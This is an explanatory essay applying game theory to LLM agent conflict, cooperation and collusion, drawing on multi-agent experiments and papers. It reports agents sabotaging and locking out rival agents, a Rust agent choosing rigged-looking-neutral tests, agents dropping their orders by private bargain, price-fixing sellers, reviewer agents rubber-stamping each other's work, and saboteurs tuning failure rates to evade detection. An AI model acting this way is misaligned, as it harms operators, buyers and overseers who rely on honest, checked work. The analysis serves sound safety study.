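Anthropic ran the closest test of these ideas on current agents, in which three copies of one model were set to rewrite the same backend in different languages. It modelled the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine, and a fourth machine held the original Python backend. Anthropic observed the agents over four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

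It sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a settlement, either by standing down or in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

All the models began with sabotage, but their episodes ended very differently. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 settled about 60% of theirs by force, according to a Business Insider article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other*. Both also left dozens of episodes unresolved, while episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly ended within two hours. In many of the truces, agents apologised in notes or commit messages, removed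 their harmful code, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended, and a truce could follow serious sabotage. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models often locked out the other agents before settling, and concluded that more capable models can take forceful action sooner without being better at coordinating.

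### Which model fits

Malice is the weakest explanation, because no agent had orders to harm another and a malicious agent would have had no reason to apologise or repair the damage. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. But an agent can know that an action breaks a rule without wanting the victim to lose.

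Rivalry explains why the fight began, since only one agent could succeed if each followed its orders literally. The agents also had enough access to make sabotage easy. But rivalry alone does not explain the truces. An agent that cared only about its own migration would have had little reason to stop after learning why the others were interfering, since only one of them could succeed either way.

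The fear model explains the escalation and many of the truces better. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and in many episodes that ended well, they stopped after recognising that their orders conflicted. In the earlier example of the reverted change, the probability of hostility was 0.63 if the agent overlooked conflicting orders and 0.22 if it considered them. If only a hostile agent would attack again, these figures fall on opposite sides of the one-third threshold. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking out its rivals, noted that this could harm "real colleagues", and weighed it against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

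Still, the fear model leaves out the fact that refraining doesn't give these agents their best outcome, as it does in the stag hunt. If all three refrain, none of the migrations gets done. The most plausible account is that incompatible orders created a rivalry and mistaken beliefs about the other agents made it worse. The AI models also behaved very differently from one another, even though they faced the same orders and could leave notes in the same places. Anthropic suspects the cause is foresight, which would be a difference between the players rather than in the rules of the game.

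Two variations of the experiment would help separate the explanations. One is to tell the agents one another's orders at the start. The fear model predicts much less sabotage in that case, while the tournament model predicts about the same amount. The other is to give the agents compatible orders without telling them that the orders are compatible, which would remove the rivalry but keep the uncertainty. Anthropic reports neither variation. Anderson expects that more aggressive training could make agents so eager to complete their tasks that subtle mistakes start conflicts even in settings meant to be cooperative.

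### The agents' own tournament

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the dispute by comparing how well the backend performed in each language. In one, the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to appear self-serving in its choice. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the codebase.

This tournament still had one winner, so the agents remained rivals, but they competed through performance and the choice of rules instead of sabotage. In Lazear's model, a gap between prizes encourages both effort and sabotage. A contest that rewards only effort must therefore deter sabotage or make it ineffective. Here the agents relied on an agreement that nobody outside the group enforced.

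The losers' concession is also evidence about their payoffs. If they had cared only about completing the migration, they would have gained by breaking the agreement once they had lost. They may have valued keeping their word or avoiding another fight. But all three agents were copies of one model, which makes it easier for them to agree on a fair test and to trust that the losers will accept the result. Agents from different developers might neither agree on a test nor trust each other to accept its result. The settlement also had a downside for the people who had given the orders, since two of the three agents abandoned their instructions under a bargain the agents had made among themselves.

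## Repeated play, cooperation and collusion

The agents that settled their fight over a backend had no outside party to enforce their agreement. Agents that expect to meet again can enforce an agreement themselves, because each can respond to a breach by refusing to cooperate later. Repeated-game theory gives the conditions under which this threat is strong enough to deter a breach. The same conditions apply both to two agents that share a test suite and to two sellers that keep their prices high.

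### Permanent punishment

In a single round of the contribute-or-withhold game, withholding always gives the higher payoff. The payoffs are T = 5 (temptation), R = 3 (reward) and P = 1 (punishment). Suppose the test suite keeps breaking, so A and B face the same choice every round, and each sees afterwards what the other did. Both follow the grim trigger rule, contributing until someone withholds and then withholding forever.

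An agent that keeps to the rule earns 3 in every round. With a discount factor δ, this is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

An agent that breaks the rule earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For these payoffs the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, contributing is worth 30 and withholding 14. At δ = 0.3, contributing is worth 4.3 and withholding 5.4, so the agents withhold. The threat is credible because once both agents withhold, neither gains by contributing alone. It is also the harshest threat available, because an agent can always secure 1 per round by withholding. No other rule can therefore keep both agents contributing in every round when δ is below 0.5.

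For an LLM agent, δ is mainly the probability that there will be another round. If that probability is always 0.9, the interaction lasts ten rounds on average, and if it is 0.5, only two. If a user shuts an agent down after one task, its δ is near zero, unless the agent cares about what happens to later copies of itself.

### A noisy public signal

Agents that share a codebase rarely see each other's actions this clearly. Suppose A and B see only whether the nightly build passes, which is a public signal because both see the same result. The build fails with probability 0.1 if both contributed and 0.5 if one withheld. Under grim trigger, both now withhold forever after the first failed build.

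Let V be the value of cooperation per round, which is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ. Both agents earn 3 today. Tomorrow, cooperation continues with probability 0.9, and otherwise each earns 1 from then on:

V = 3(1 − δ) + δ(0.9V + 0.1 × 1).

At δ = 0.9 this gives V = 0.39 / 0.19 ≈ 2.05. An agent that withholds once earns 5 today but faces a 50% chance of punishment:

5 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1.87.

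Contributing is still the better choice, so cooperation remains an equilibrium, but its value falls from 3 to 2.05. The lowest δ that sustains cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.77.

The loss comes from punishing innocent agents. In this equilibrium nobody withholds before the first failure, so both agents know that the failure was an accident. They have to punish it anyway, because otherwise each would gain by withholding. The first accident comes after ten rounds on average, and patience makes the result worse. At δ = 0.99, cooperation is worth only 1.18 per round, because the agents give most weight to the rounds after that accident.

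### Forgiveness

The agents can do better by ending the punishment after a fixed number of rounds and starting again. The table shows the value per round at δ = 0.9.

| Length of punishment | Contributing | Withholding once | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.20 | No |
| 4 rounds | 2.53 | 2.54 | No |
| 5 rounds | 2.46 | 2.45 | Yes |
| 10 rounds | 2.26 | 2.17 | Yes |
| Forever | 2.05 | 1.87 | Yes |

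Five rounds is the shortest punishment that deters withholding, and it recovers much of the value lost under permanent punishment. Withholding gains an agent 2 and raises the chance of punishment by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so each punishment must cost the agent at least 2 / 0.4 = 5. Agents that always contribute are still punished after one round in ten, which costs them at least 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 per round. Fine-tuning the length of the punishment could therefore raise the value to 2.5, but no further as long as both agents are punished alike.

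Better evidence therefore helps more than harsher punishment. If the build failed by accident only 1% of the time, the unavoidable loss would fall from 0.5 to about 0.04. At 30%, the loss would be 3 and cooperation would be impossible at any δ.

Tit-for-tat is the best-known forgiving rule for agents that can see each other's actions but sometimes slip. An agent using it contributes first, then copies its partner's last action. It forgives a partner that returns to contributing, but if both agents use it, a single slip can lead them to take turns retaliating indefinitely. However rare the slips are, in the long run the two agents spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the payoff table, and each receives an average payoff of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

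A more generous version ignores some defections at random, but it can't ignore too many. If B ignores a fraction g of A's defections, a single defection gains A 2 now and loses it 3(1 − g) on average in the next round. At δ = 0.9, A therefore has a reason to keep contributing only if 0.9 × 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 0.26. If both agents use g = 0.25, one accidental defection sets off three retaliations on average before either agent ignores one.

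### What the folk theorem allows

Grim trigger can sustain many outcomes besides mutual contribution. The folk theorem holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the test-suite game, an agent can guarantee itself 1. Suppose B contributes in every round and A contributes in two of every five rounds. A then averages 4.2 per round and B averages 1.2. If the agents are patient enough, this is an equilibrium, because B prefers 1.2 to the 1 it would earn once A began to punish it.

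Permanent withholding is also an equilibrium. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use grim trigger to prove that repetition can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the single round. They add that the proof does not rule out bad equilibria, including the one in which every player defects in every round.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the result to noisy public signals. The theorem requires signals that help the players tell whose deviation caused a bad result. A build that only passes or fails doesn't provide this information, which is why both agents had to be punished after a failure and cooperation was worth at most 2.5. Suppose the build log also names the module that failed, and that when an agent withholds, its own module is the likelier one to fail. The agents can then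 shift future payoff from the agent whose module failed to its partner, for example by letting the partner withhold for a while. An accidental failure now mostly transfers payoff between them instead of destroying it, and both agents' payoffs can get arbitrarily close to 3 as δ approaches 1. This is a reason to keep logs that attribute failures in a shared codebase, even if imperfectly.

The 1994 theorem assumes a finite number of actions and signals. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for companies whose models advise large populations of clients. Each company chooses what mix of instructions to give, so it has infinitely many possible actions. It sees how its clients' games turned out but not which model advised their opponents. Patient companies can still sustain every outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself, with no company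 able to gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating.

The folk theorem's main weakness is its generality. A and B could cooperate, take turns exploiting each other, or never cooperate, and each outcome would fit some equilibrium. The theorem describes which outcomes patient agents could sustain, but not how likely each one is, so predicting their behavior requires a separate argument about how agents select one equilibrium among many.

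### Private signals

The argument also relies on both agents seeing the same failed build. Suppose instead that each agent checks the other's work and only it sees the result. Grim trigger then no longer sustains cooperation. If A's check fails in the first round, A can reason that B was following the rule and contributed, so the check must be wrong. B's own check probably passed, and B is about to contribute again. Withholding would set off needless retaliation, so A prefers to ignore the failure. But if A ignores failures, B can withhold without being punished.

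Ely and Välimäki (2002), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed how to avoid this problem. Each agent randomises so that its partner earns the same by contributing as by withholding, whatever has happened before. The partner therefore does not need to work out what the other agent saw. Theorists now call such equilibria belief-free.

To see how this works, suppose each check is right 90% of the time and δ is 0.9. Both agents begin by contributing and then use these rules:

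- After contributing and seeing a good result, contribute again.
- After contributing and seeing a bad result, withhold with probability 0.17.
- After withholding and seeing a good result, contribute with probability 0.09.
- After withholding and seeing a bad result, withhold again.

Under these rules, A expects 2.75 per round when B is contributing and 1.125 when B is withholding. The difference, totalled over all future rounds and discounted to today, is about 14.6. If A withholds while B is contributing, A gains 2. Withholding also raises the chance of a bad result from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes B 0.8 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14 more likely to stop contributing. A's expected loss from this is about 0.14 × 14.6 ≈ 2, which cancels the gain. The gain and expected loss also cancel when B is withholding, where A's gain is 1.

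Both agents average 2.75, so cooperation can survive when evidence is private. But the equilibrium is fragile, because an agent that is exactly indifferent between its actions has no reason to randomise at the rates that keep its partner indifferent. A small error in those rates gives the partner a clear reason to prefer one action. LLM agents that haven't calculated these rates are unlikely to choose them. A designer can turn this into the easier problem with public signals by publishing the results of checks to both agents.

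### A known last round

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on the agents not knowing when the game will end. If A and B know that round ten is the last, neither can punish what the other does in it, so both withhold. Both know this will happen whatever they do in round nine, so they have no reason to contribute in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so each agent earns 10 in total instead of 30.

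This reasoning, called backward induction, requires each agent to be sure that the other will follow it too. People don't follow it exactly. *SODE* (2026), which tests LLM agents in such games, notes that human cooperation often collapses near the end, and that a few players who cooperate unconditionally can soften the collapse. Reputation theory explains why even a small doubt about a partner's type can restore cooperation in the early rounds.

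An operator can weaken the end effect by not telling agents how many rounds remain, but an agent that can see a step limit or deadline can work this out itself. The end effect doesn't arise in the stag hunt, where two agents that trust each other can refrain from attacking even in the last round.

### Repeated games between LLM agents

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether repetition makes agents cooperate in practice. They had six models (counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two) play the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points. In the repeated games, each round was followed by another with probability 0.8, and the agents could see the previous three rounds. The average payoff rose from 0.07 in single rounds to 0.59 with repetition, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone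 cooperates.

The agents often justified a choice by how it would influence their partner, which is what the theory assumes. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually displaced the others, the average reached 0.99. The simulation only changes the shares of these six models, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained new ones to exploit the cooperators.

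Changing the continuation probability δ from 0.7 to 0.8 or 0.9 made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the threshold for sustaining cooperation is (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5, and all three values lie above it. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents ignore δ. A test of that would compare values on either side of 0.5.

LLM agents seem to have the most trouble with forgiveness. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) found that models of the GPT-4 generation could cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but often became unforgiving after a defection. Those models are now outdated, and most such studies used games of no more than ten rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models in four games and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Their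 games ran for up to 500 rounds, with a 0.99 probability of another round after each one.

Showing models a longer history of past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more throughout. With no history, most models defected, as theory predicts, since an agent can't punish a defection it can't see.

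The theory doesn't predict the decline in cooperation with longer histories. An agent that sees 80 rounds can still follow any rule that needs only two, so every equilibrium available with a shorter history remains available. Liu and colleagues suggest that one stray defection provokes a retaliation, and that the record of both then stays in the prompt for dozens of rounds and leads to more defections. To test this, they kept the prompt equally long but replaced the real history with invented cooperative rounds. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the history mattered more than its length.

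They also fine-tuned one model, Mistral-7B, on reasoning that looked ahead to long-run rewards. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game, even though the training examples came from only one of the four games. This is weaker evidence that the model lacked foresight, because 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation and the model may simply have learned to cooperate more.

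Showing agents only the last few rounds would be an easy way to make them more forgiving, but it would also help a saboteur that attacks, behaves well until its partner can no longer see the attack, and then attacks again. Results from small open-weight models also may not hold for stronger ones. Tewolde and colleagues found that the length of the visible history made little difference, but they tested only two, three and four rounds.

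In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) report that repetition often lowered cooperation. They gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish personality and had pairs play either one round or ten. Pairs of cooperative agents always cooperated, but other pairs generally cooperated less over ten rounds than in one.

The finding is weak evidence about repetition in general. All the agents ran on GPT-4o and knew from the start that there would be ten rounds. The comparison uses only the tenth, when the agents had no future rounds to consider, and doesn't show how much they cooperated in the first nine. But end effects such as backward induction can't explain why cooperation also fell in a game where cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does. The agents may have been reacting to what happened earlier, as Liu and colleagues' agents did.

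In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic presents this as an example of conformity but doesn't give figures or say whether the agents knew when the game would end. If they did, a likely explanation is that each copy worked out the best moment to exploit the others and all chose the same one, so each received a reward of 1 instead of the 5 it expected.

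Copies of one model can fail to cooperate even though they can expect to choose alike, which makes mutual contribution the better option. Shaki and colleagues' model helps explain why. In it, a provider that cares about the total payoff of all its clients tells them to cooperate, even in a single round, if they meet each other often enough. In one example, an AI model that advises 90% of the players tells them to cooperate, while a rival that advises the other 10% tells its clients to defect and earns more per client. By contrast, each agent in Anthropic's experiment chose separately. Today's models mostly serve individual users, so shared weights alone are a poor reason to expect cooperation.

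### How sellers keep prices high

So far, the cooperation has been the kind an operator would want. Suppose instead that three agents sell the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. Buyers want 24 units per round, will pay up to 20 per unit, and buy from the cheapest seller, or equally from all three if the prices match. If everyone charges 20, the total profit is 240 and each seller earns 80. A seller that charges 19.99 takes the whole market and earns almost 240. If the others respond by cutting their price to 10 and keeping it there, nobody makes a profit from then on.

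This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 240, R = 80 and P = 0, and the condition for keeping prices high is the one for keeping a test suite in repair:

δ ≥ (240 − 80) / (240 − 0) = 2/3.

With n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.875 for eight. Software agents can change prices every few minutes, which pushes δ close to 1 because a seller that undercuts the others gains for only a few minutes before they respond. The sellers don't need to exchange messages or make an agreement. When they keep prices high only because each expects the others to retaliate, economists call it tacit collusion.

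*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) adds noise to a model of collusion. Firms agree to hold back output but see only the market price, not one another's sales. The price can fall because a firm has cheated or because demand is weak. When it drops below a set level, all the firms expand output for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. This is the forgiving punishment described above, triggered by a low price instead of a failed build.

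With the numbers in that example, the firms would keep prices high for ten rounds on average and then fight a price war for five. They would spend a third of their time in price wars although no firm ever cheated. An investigator who saw one of these wars could easily conclude that the market was competitive, even though the war helped sustain the cartel.

### Price-fixing by LLM agents

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game of this kind, where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on explicit price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

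Anthropic calls both cases collusion. The evidence is much clearer for the private channel, where the agents wrote down their agreement. Without a private channel, matching prices are ambiguous, because competing sellers with equal costs would also end up at the same price. Prices that stayed well above cost would point to collusion, but Anthropic doesn't report the price levels. If the prices were high, the board is a likely cause. It shows every price cut immediately, so the sellers can punish cheating without the accidental price wars of Green and Porter's model. Open records therefore help agents maintain a codebase, but they also help sellers overcharge.

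Older models also colluded when they could talk. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a LessWrong post, o3 read the logs of simulated auctions and scored them for illegal conduct. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These percentages depend on the judgement of o3 alone, which was also one of the sellers. Telling agents that a practice harms others may not stop them. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents secret tools for helping each other in a bluffing game and a game about managing a shared resource. The agents accepted the tools when doing so gave them an advantage, even though the tools' descriptions called them unfair and harmful to others.

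How much collusion an observer finds depends on the definition. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines it as secretive cooperation that harms another party, which would leave out agents that match prices on a public board. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* includes tacit coordination, as well as cartels that agents form in ordinary language and cartels that hide their messages in innocent-looking text. A monitor that only reads messages can catch the ordinary-language cartels but will miss sellers that coordinate through public prices without messaging each other.

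### Agents that approve each other's work

Reviewers can collude in the same way as sellers. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech found in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026) that paired agents came to approve each other's work without doing the checks their instructions required.

Repeated play is one reason this could happen. Suppose A and B review each other's code, and "contribute" in the original table means "approve without checking". Each earns 3 if both approve and 1 if both reject. If only one approves, the one that rejects earns 5, because its own code is accepted and it also looks like a careful reviewer. Two agents that stay paired can sustain mutual approval whenever δ is at least 0.5. The table doesn't include a payoff for the operator, who wants the code checked.

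Changing the pairs weakens this arrangement. Suppose that in each round an agent reviews with one of ten partners, drawn at random, and that a partner it has crossed can retaliate only when the two meet again. Rejecting a partner's work still gains 2 now, but the loss of 2 in later rounds comes only a tenth as often. Mutual approval then requires

2 ≤ 0.1 × 2 × δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 10/11 ≈ 0.91.

Tewolde and colleagues' results suggest that LLM agents respond in the same direction, since cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round, even though the agents could see each other's past behaviour. But rotating partners to prevent collusion may not stop copies of one model from approving each other's work, because a shared bias towards approving could be enough without any threat of retaliation. Rotation also removes the repeated contact that gives the same agents a reason to repair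 a shared test suite.

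## Bayesian tests for an adversarial partner

The threat of punishment that sustains cooperation in a repeated game doesn't deter a saboteur that gains from the damage. An agent has to work out whether its partner is such a saboteur and then decide whether to keep working with it. Bayes' rule, which earlier gave A's belief after one failed test, also works for a long record of results. The arithmetic is easier when A writes its belief as odds.

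### Evidence in odds form

Suppose A gives B one task after another and checks each result. An honest partner's tasks fail 10% of the time and a saboteur's fail 40% of the time. A's prior that B is a saboteur is 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then takes the form

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if B is a saboteur, divided by its probability if B is honest. A failed task has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and a successful one has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3. If three of the first five tasks fail, the odds become

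(1/9) × 4³ × (2/3)² ≈ 3.16,

which is a probability of 3.16 / 4.16 ≈ 0.76. The order of the results makes no difference. A single failure on the first task would raise A's belief to 0.31, and six successes in a row would lower it to just under 0.01.

The result depends heavily on how often A assumes a saboteur's tasks fail. If A assumes they fail 15% of the time, each failure has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and each success a ratio of 0.94. The same three failures in five tasks then give a posterior of only 0.25.

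### How long a verdict takes

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard way to decide when to stop collecting such evidence. In his sequential test, A sets an upper and a lower limit in advance for the odds that B is a saboteur, then updates the odds after every task. A declares B a saboteur if the odds reach the upper limit, declares B honest if they reach the lower one, and otherwise assigns another task. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

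Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives a simple estimate of how long the test will take:

expected rounds ≈ required change in log-odds / average change per round.

To go from a belief of 0.1 to 0.95, the odds must rise from 1/9 to 19. That is a factor of 171, or ln 171 ≈ 5.14 in log-odds. If B is a saboteur whose tasks fail 40% of the time, the average change per task is

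0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.311.

A therefore needs about 5.14 / 0.311 ≈ 17 rounds. If the saboteur's tasks fail 15% of the time and A tests for that rate, the average change per round is only 0.0122 and A needs about 420 rounds. Both figures are slightly low, because the last failure usually moves the odds past the limit.

An honest partner passes more quickly. In the test for a 40% saboteur, the log-odds that it is a saboteur fall by 0.226 per task on average, so A's belief drops from 0.1 to 0.01 in about 11 tasks. However long the test runs, an honest partner has at most a 1 in 171 chance of reaching the 95% limit and being wrongly judged a saboteur.

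The subtle saboteur does more damage before A catches it. A saboteur with a 40% failure rate causes about 0.3 × 17 ≈ 5 more failures than an honest partner would, while one with a 15% rate causes about 0.05 × 420 = 21. Near the honest rate, halving the extra failure rate roughly quadruples the time to a verdict, so the total number of extra failures roughly doubles. A saboteur that plans ahead can exploit this by keeping its failure rate close to the honest one.

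A can shorten the test by reducing ordinary failures. If better tools cut the honest failure rate from 10% to 1%, a saboteur that adds five percentage points fails 6% of the time, and A can identify it in about 87 rounds instead of 420. Reliable infrastructure therefore also improves security, because it makes sabotage easier to distinguish from accidents.

### When to exclude a partner

A belief of 0.76 doesn't settle what A should do. Let C_E be the cost of excluding an honest partner and C_T the cost of trusting a saboteur. If p is the probability that B is a saboteur, A should exclude B when

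p × C_T > (1 − p) × C_E, or p > C_E / (C_E + C_T).

In the earlier example of a module that A could build on or replace, rejecting a sound module lowered A's payoff by 2 and building on a sabotaged one lowered it by 4. The rule gives a threshold of 2/6, or one third, as before. A should therefore stop building on B's code well before its belief that B is a saboteur reaches 0.76. A 95% threshold would make sense only if excluding an honest partner lowered A's payoff 19 times as much as trusting a saboteur.

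With a limit of one third, A identifies the 40% saboteur in about five rounds instead of 17. But the guarantee for honest partners is much weaker, since an honest partner's chance of eventually reaching the limit can now be as high as 22%.

Excluding B also stops A from getting new evidence about B, so A can't learn that the exclusion was a mistake. Mistaken trust, by contrast, can be corrected when B later fails. A can instead restrict B to low-stakes tasks, which limits the damage and still produces results to learn from.

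### Malinovskiy's moderation example

We can use the same calculation to check one of the two numerical examples in Malinovskiy's combined scheme. In this example, a chat moderator chooses whether to allow, filter or refuse each request from users who may be legitimate or adversarial. The table shows the moderator's printed payoffs and what they imply when the user is an adversary with probability p.

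| Action | Legitimate user | Adversary | Expected payoff | At p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 3 | −6 | 3 − 9p | 1.65 |
| Filter | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2p | 0.70 |
| Refuse | 2 | 3 | 2 + p | 2.15 |

Allowing beats refusing when 3 − 9p > 2 + p, or p < 0.1. Filtering is never best, because refusing earns the moderator more against both kinds of user.

Malinovskiy reports that over 10,000 simulated rounds, with an actual p of 0.15, the moderator settled on allowing 65% of requests, filtering 25% and refusing 10%. This mix doesn't follow from the payoffs. A player has a reason to mix actions only if those actions earn the same, and at p = 0.15 refusing every request is strictly best. The reported mix would earn 1.46 per request, compared with 2.15 for refusing all of them.

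Evidence about individual users could justify part of the mix. A moderator that updated its belief p about each user would allow those with p below 0.1 and refuse the rest, but it would still never filter. Malinovskiy adds that labels such as "benign educational request" can shift the payoffs, but doesn't say how much they change the moderator's payoffs.

The error is probably in the reward for refusing legitimate users. Malinovskiy calls refusing them "safe but suboptimal", but it gives the moderator a higher payoff than filtering them. If that payoff were -2 instead of 2, each action would be best for some range of p: allowing below 0.29, filtering between 0.29 and 0.43, and refusing above 0.43. At p = 0.15, though, the moderator would allow any user it knew nothing more about.

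### A traveller with a hidden opponent

When a task fails, A knows that something went wrong, but often an agent sees only that it earned less than it expected. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) models this case with a traveller who crosses a network. She collects a payoff the first time she reaches each point, and each step subtracts from her total. Each turn, an opponent can cut the payoff at one neighbouring point by 30%. The traveller doesn't know the true payoffs, so a low one may be due to the opponent or to her own wrong estimate.

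Suppose the traveller's expected payoff is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and she receives 7. That payoff is about 4.4 times as likely after a cut as without one. If she had put the probability of a cut at this point at 0.4, she should now raise it to about 0.75. With a standard deviation of 4, the payoff would be only 1.9 times as likely after a cut, and the probability would rise only to 0.56. She therefore learns less from a low payoff when her expectations are vague.

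Her prior for a cut depends on how her opponent thinks. A "Type 0" opponent cuts the best neighbouring payoff. A "Type 1" opponent expects her to avoid that point and cuts the second best. If π is her probability of facing Type 0, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the point she chose was the best and the second best, then

Pr(cut) = πq₁ + (1 − π)q₂.

The posterior in the main text of Banks and colleagues is correct only if the chosen point is certain to be one of the best two, but their appendix also allows for worse points. After each payoff, the traveller updates π, which she describes with a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability. She starts from Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of 0.5. If a payoff makes Type 0 60% likely, the distribution becomes Beta(1.6, 1.4) and its mean rises only to 0.53, so she needs many steps to learn how her opponent thinks.

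In one run on a six-by-six grid, the traveller earned 56.56 with no opponent, 29.63 when she ignored an opponent who was present, and 41.24 when she planned for one. The average gain was smaller. Over 100 simulated networks, planning for a real opponent raised her earnings by about 5 points, and wrongly assuming one lowered them by nearly 5. When the two errors reduce earnings by about the same amount, the rule for exclusion gives a threshold near one half, so she should plan for an opponent when she thinks one is more likely than not.

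An opponent reduced the traveller's average reward from about 70 to between 30 and 40, and she recovered only about 5 points by reasoning about him. She never tests whether an opponent exists, because the simulation fixes in advance whether she believes in one.

### Types missing from the list

A's test of B is an example of type-based reasoning. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes this as a method in which an agent assumes that its partner has one of several known types and plans its moves according to its current belief about which type that is. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat a type as a program that takes in the history of play and returns a probability for each action. They prove that A's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if B's true type is among the known types, has a positive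 prior and never changes.

A player can predict its partner accurately without learning the partner's type. In one of their examples, a partner cooperates as long as the other player does. If the other player defects, the partner starts retaliating forever with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. A player that always cooperates will predict this partner perfectly and never learn which type it is. Similarly, A can't distinguish an honest partner from a saboteur waiting for a situation that hasn't come up yet.

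This test can give the wrong answer when B's true type is missing from A's list, just as A misjudged the reverted change because an explanation was missing. Suppose B is harmless but clumsy and fails 30% of its tasks, while A's list contains only honest partners that fail 10% of the time and saboteurs that fail 40% of the time. B's record fits the saboteur type better, so the log-odds that B is a saboteur rise by an average of 0.132 per task, and A becomes 95% sure of sabotage after about 39 rounds. A will eventually reach the same conclusion about any partner that fails more than about 23% of the time. A real saboteur that fails only 15% of the time fits the honest type better, and A's belief that it is a saboteur drops to 0.01 after about 18 rounds.

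Adding types to the list helps, but it may also show that the evidence isn't enough to tell whether B is a saboteur. Suppose A keeps a prior of 0.1 for saboteurs and assigns 0.2 to clumsy partners, who also fail 40% of the time. After three failures in five tasks, the posterior probability of sabotage is now 0.31 instead of 0.76. No number of failures can raise it above one third, because each failure is equally likely under both types. A can still conclude that B's work is bad, which may be reason enough to stop using it.

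A posterior compares the types on A's list without showing whether any of them is right. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) presents a way to test a single hypothesis about B. A repeatedly simulates what B would have done if the hypothesis were true, scores the real and simulated actions by how well they fit it, and measures how much the scores differ by chance. If the difference for the real actions is unusually large, A rejects the hypothesis, even if it has no better one.

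Suppose the clumsy partner fails 60 of 200 tasks. A's posterior for sabotage is then practically 1. But a saboteur with a 40% failure rate would have only about a 0.2% chance of failing 60 or fewer, and an honest partner would almost never fail that many. A should therefore reject both hypotheses. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that the agent then build a new hypothesis or fall back on a default such as a maximin strategy, which maximises the result it can guarantee whatever the partner does. Their check is passive, however, so it can't detect behaviour that the situation has never prompted.

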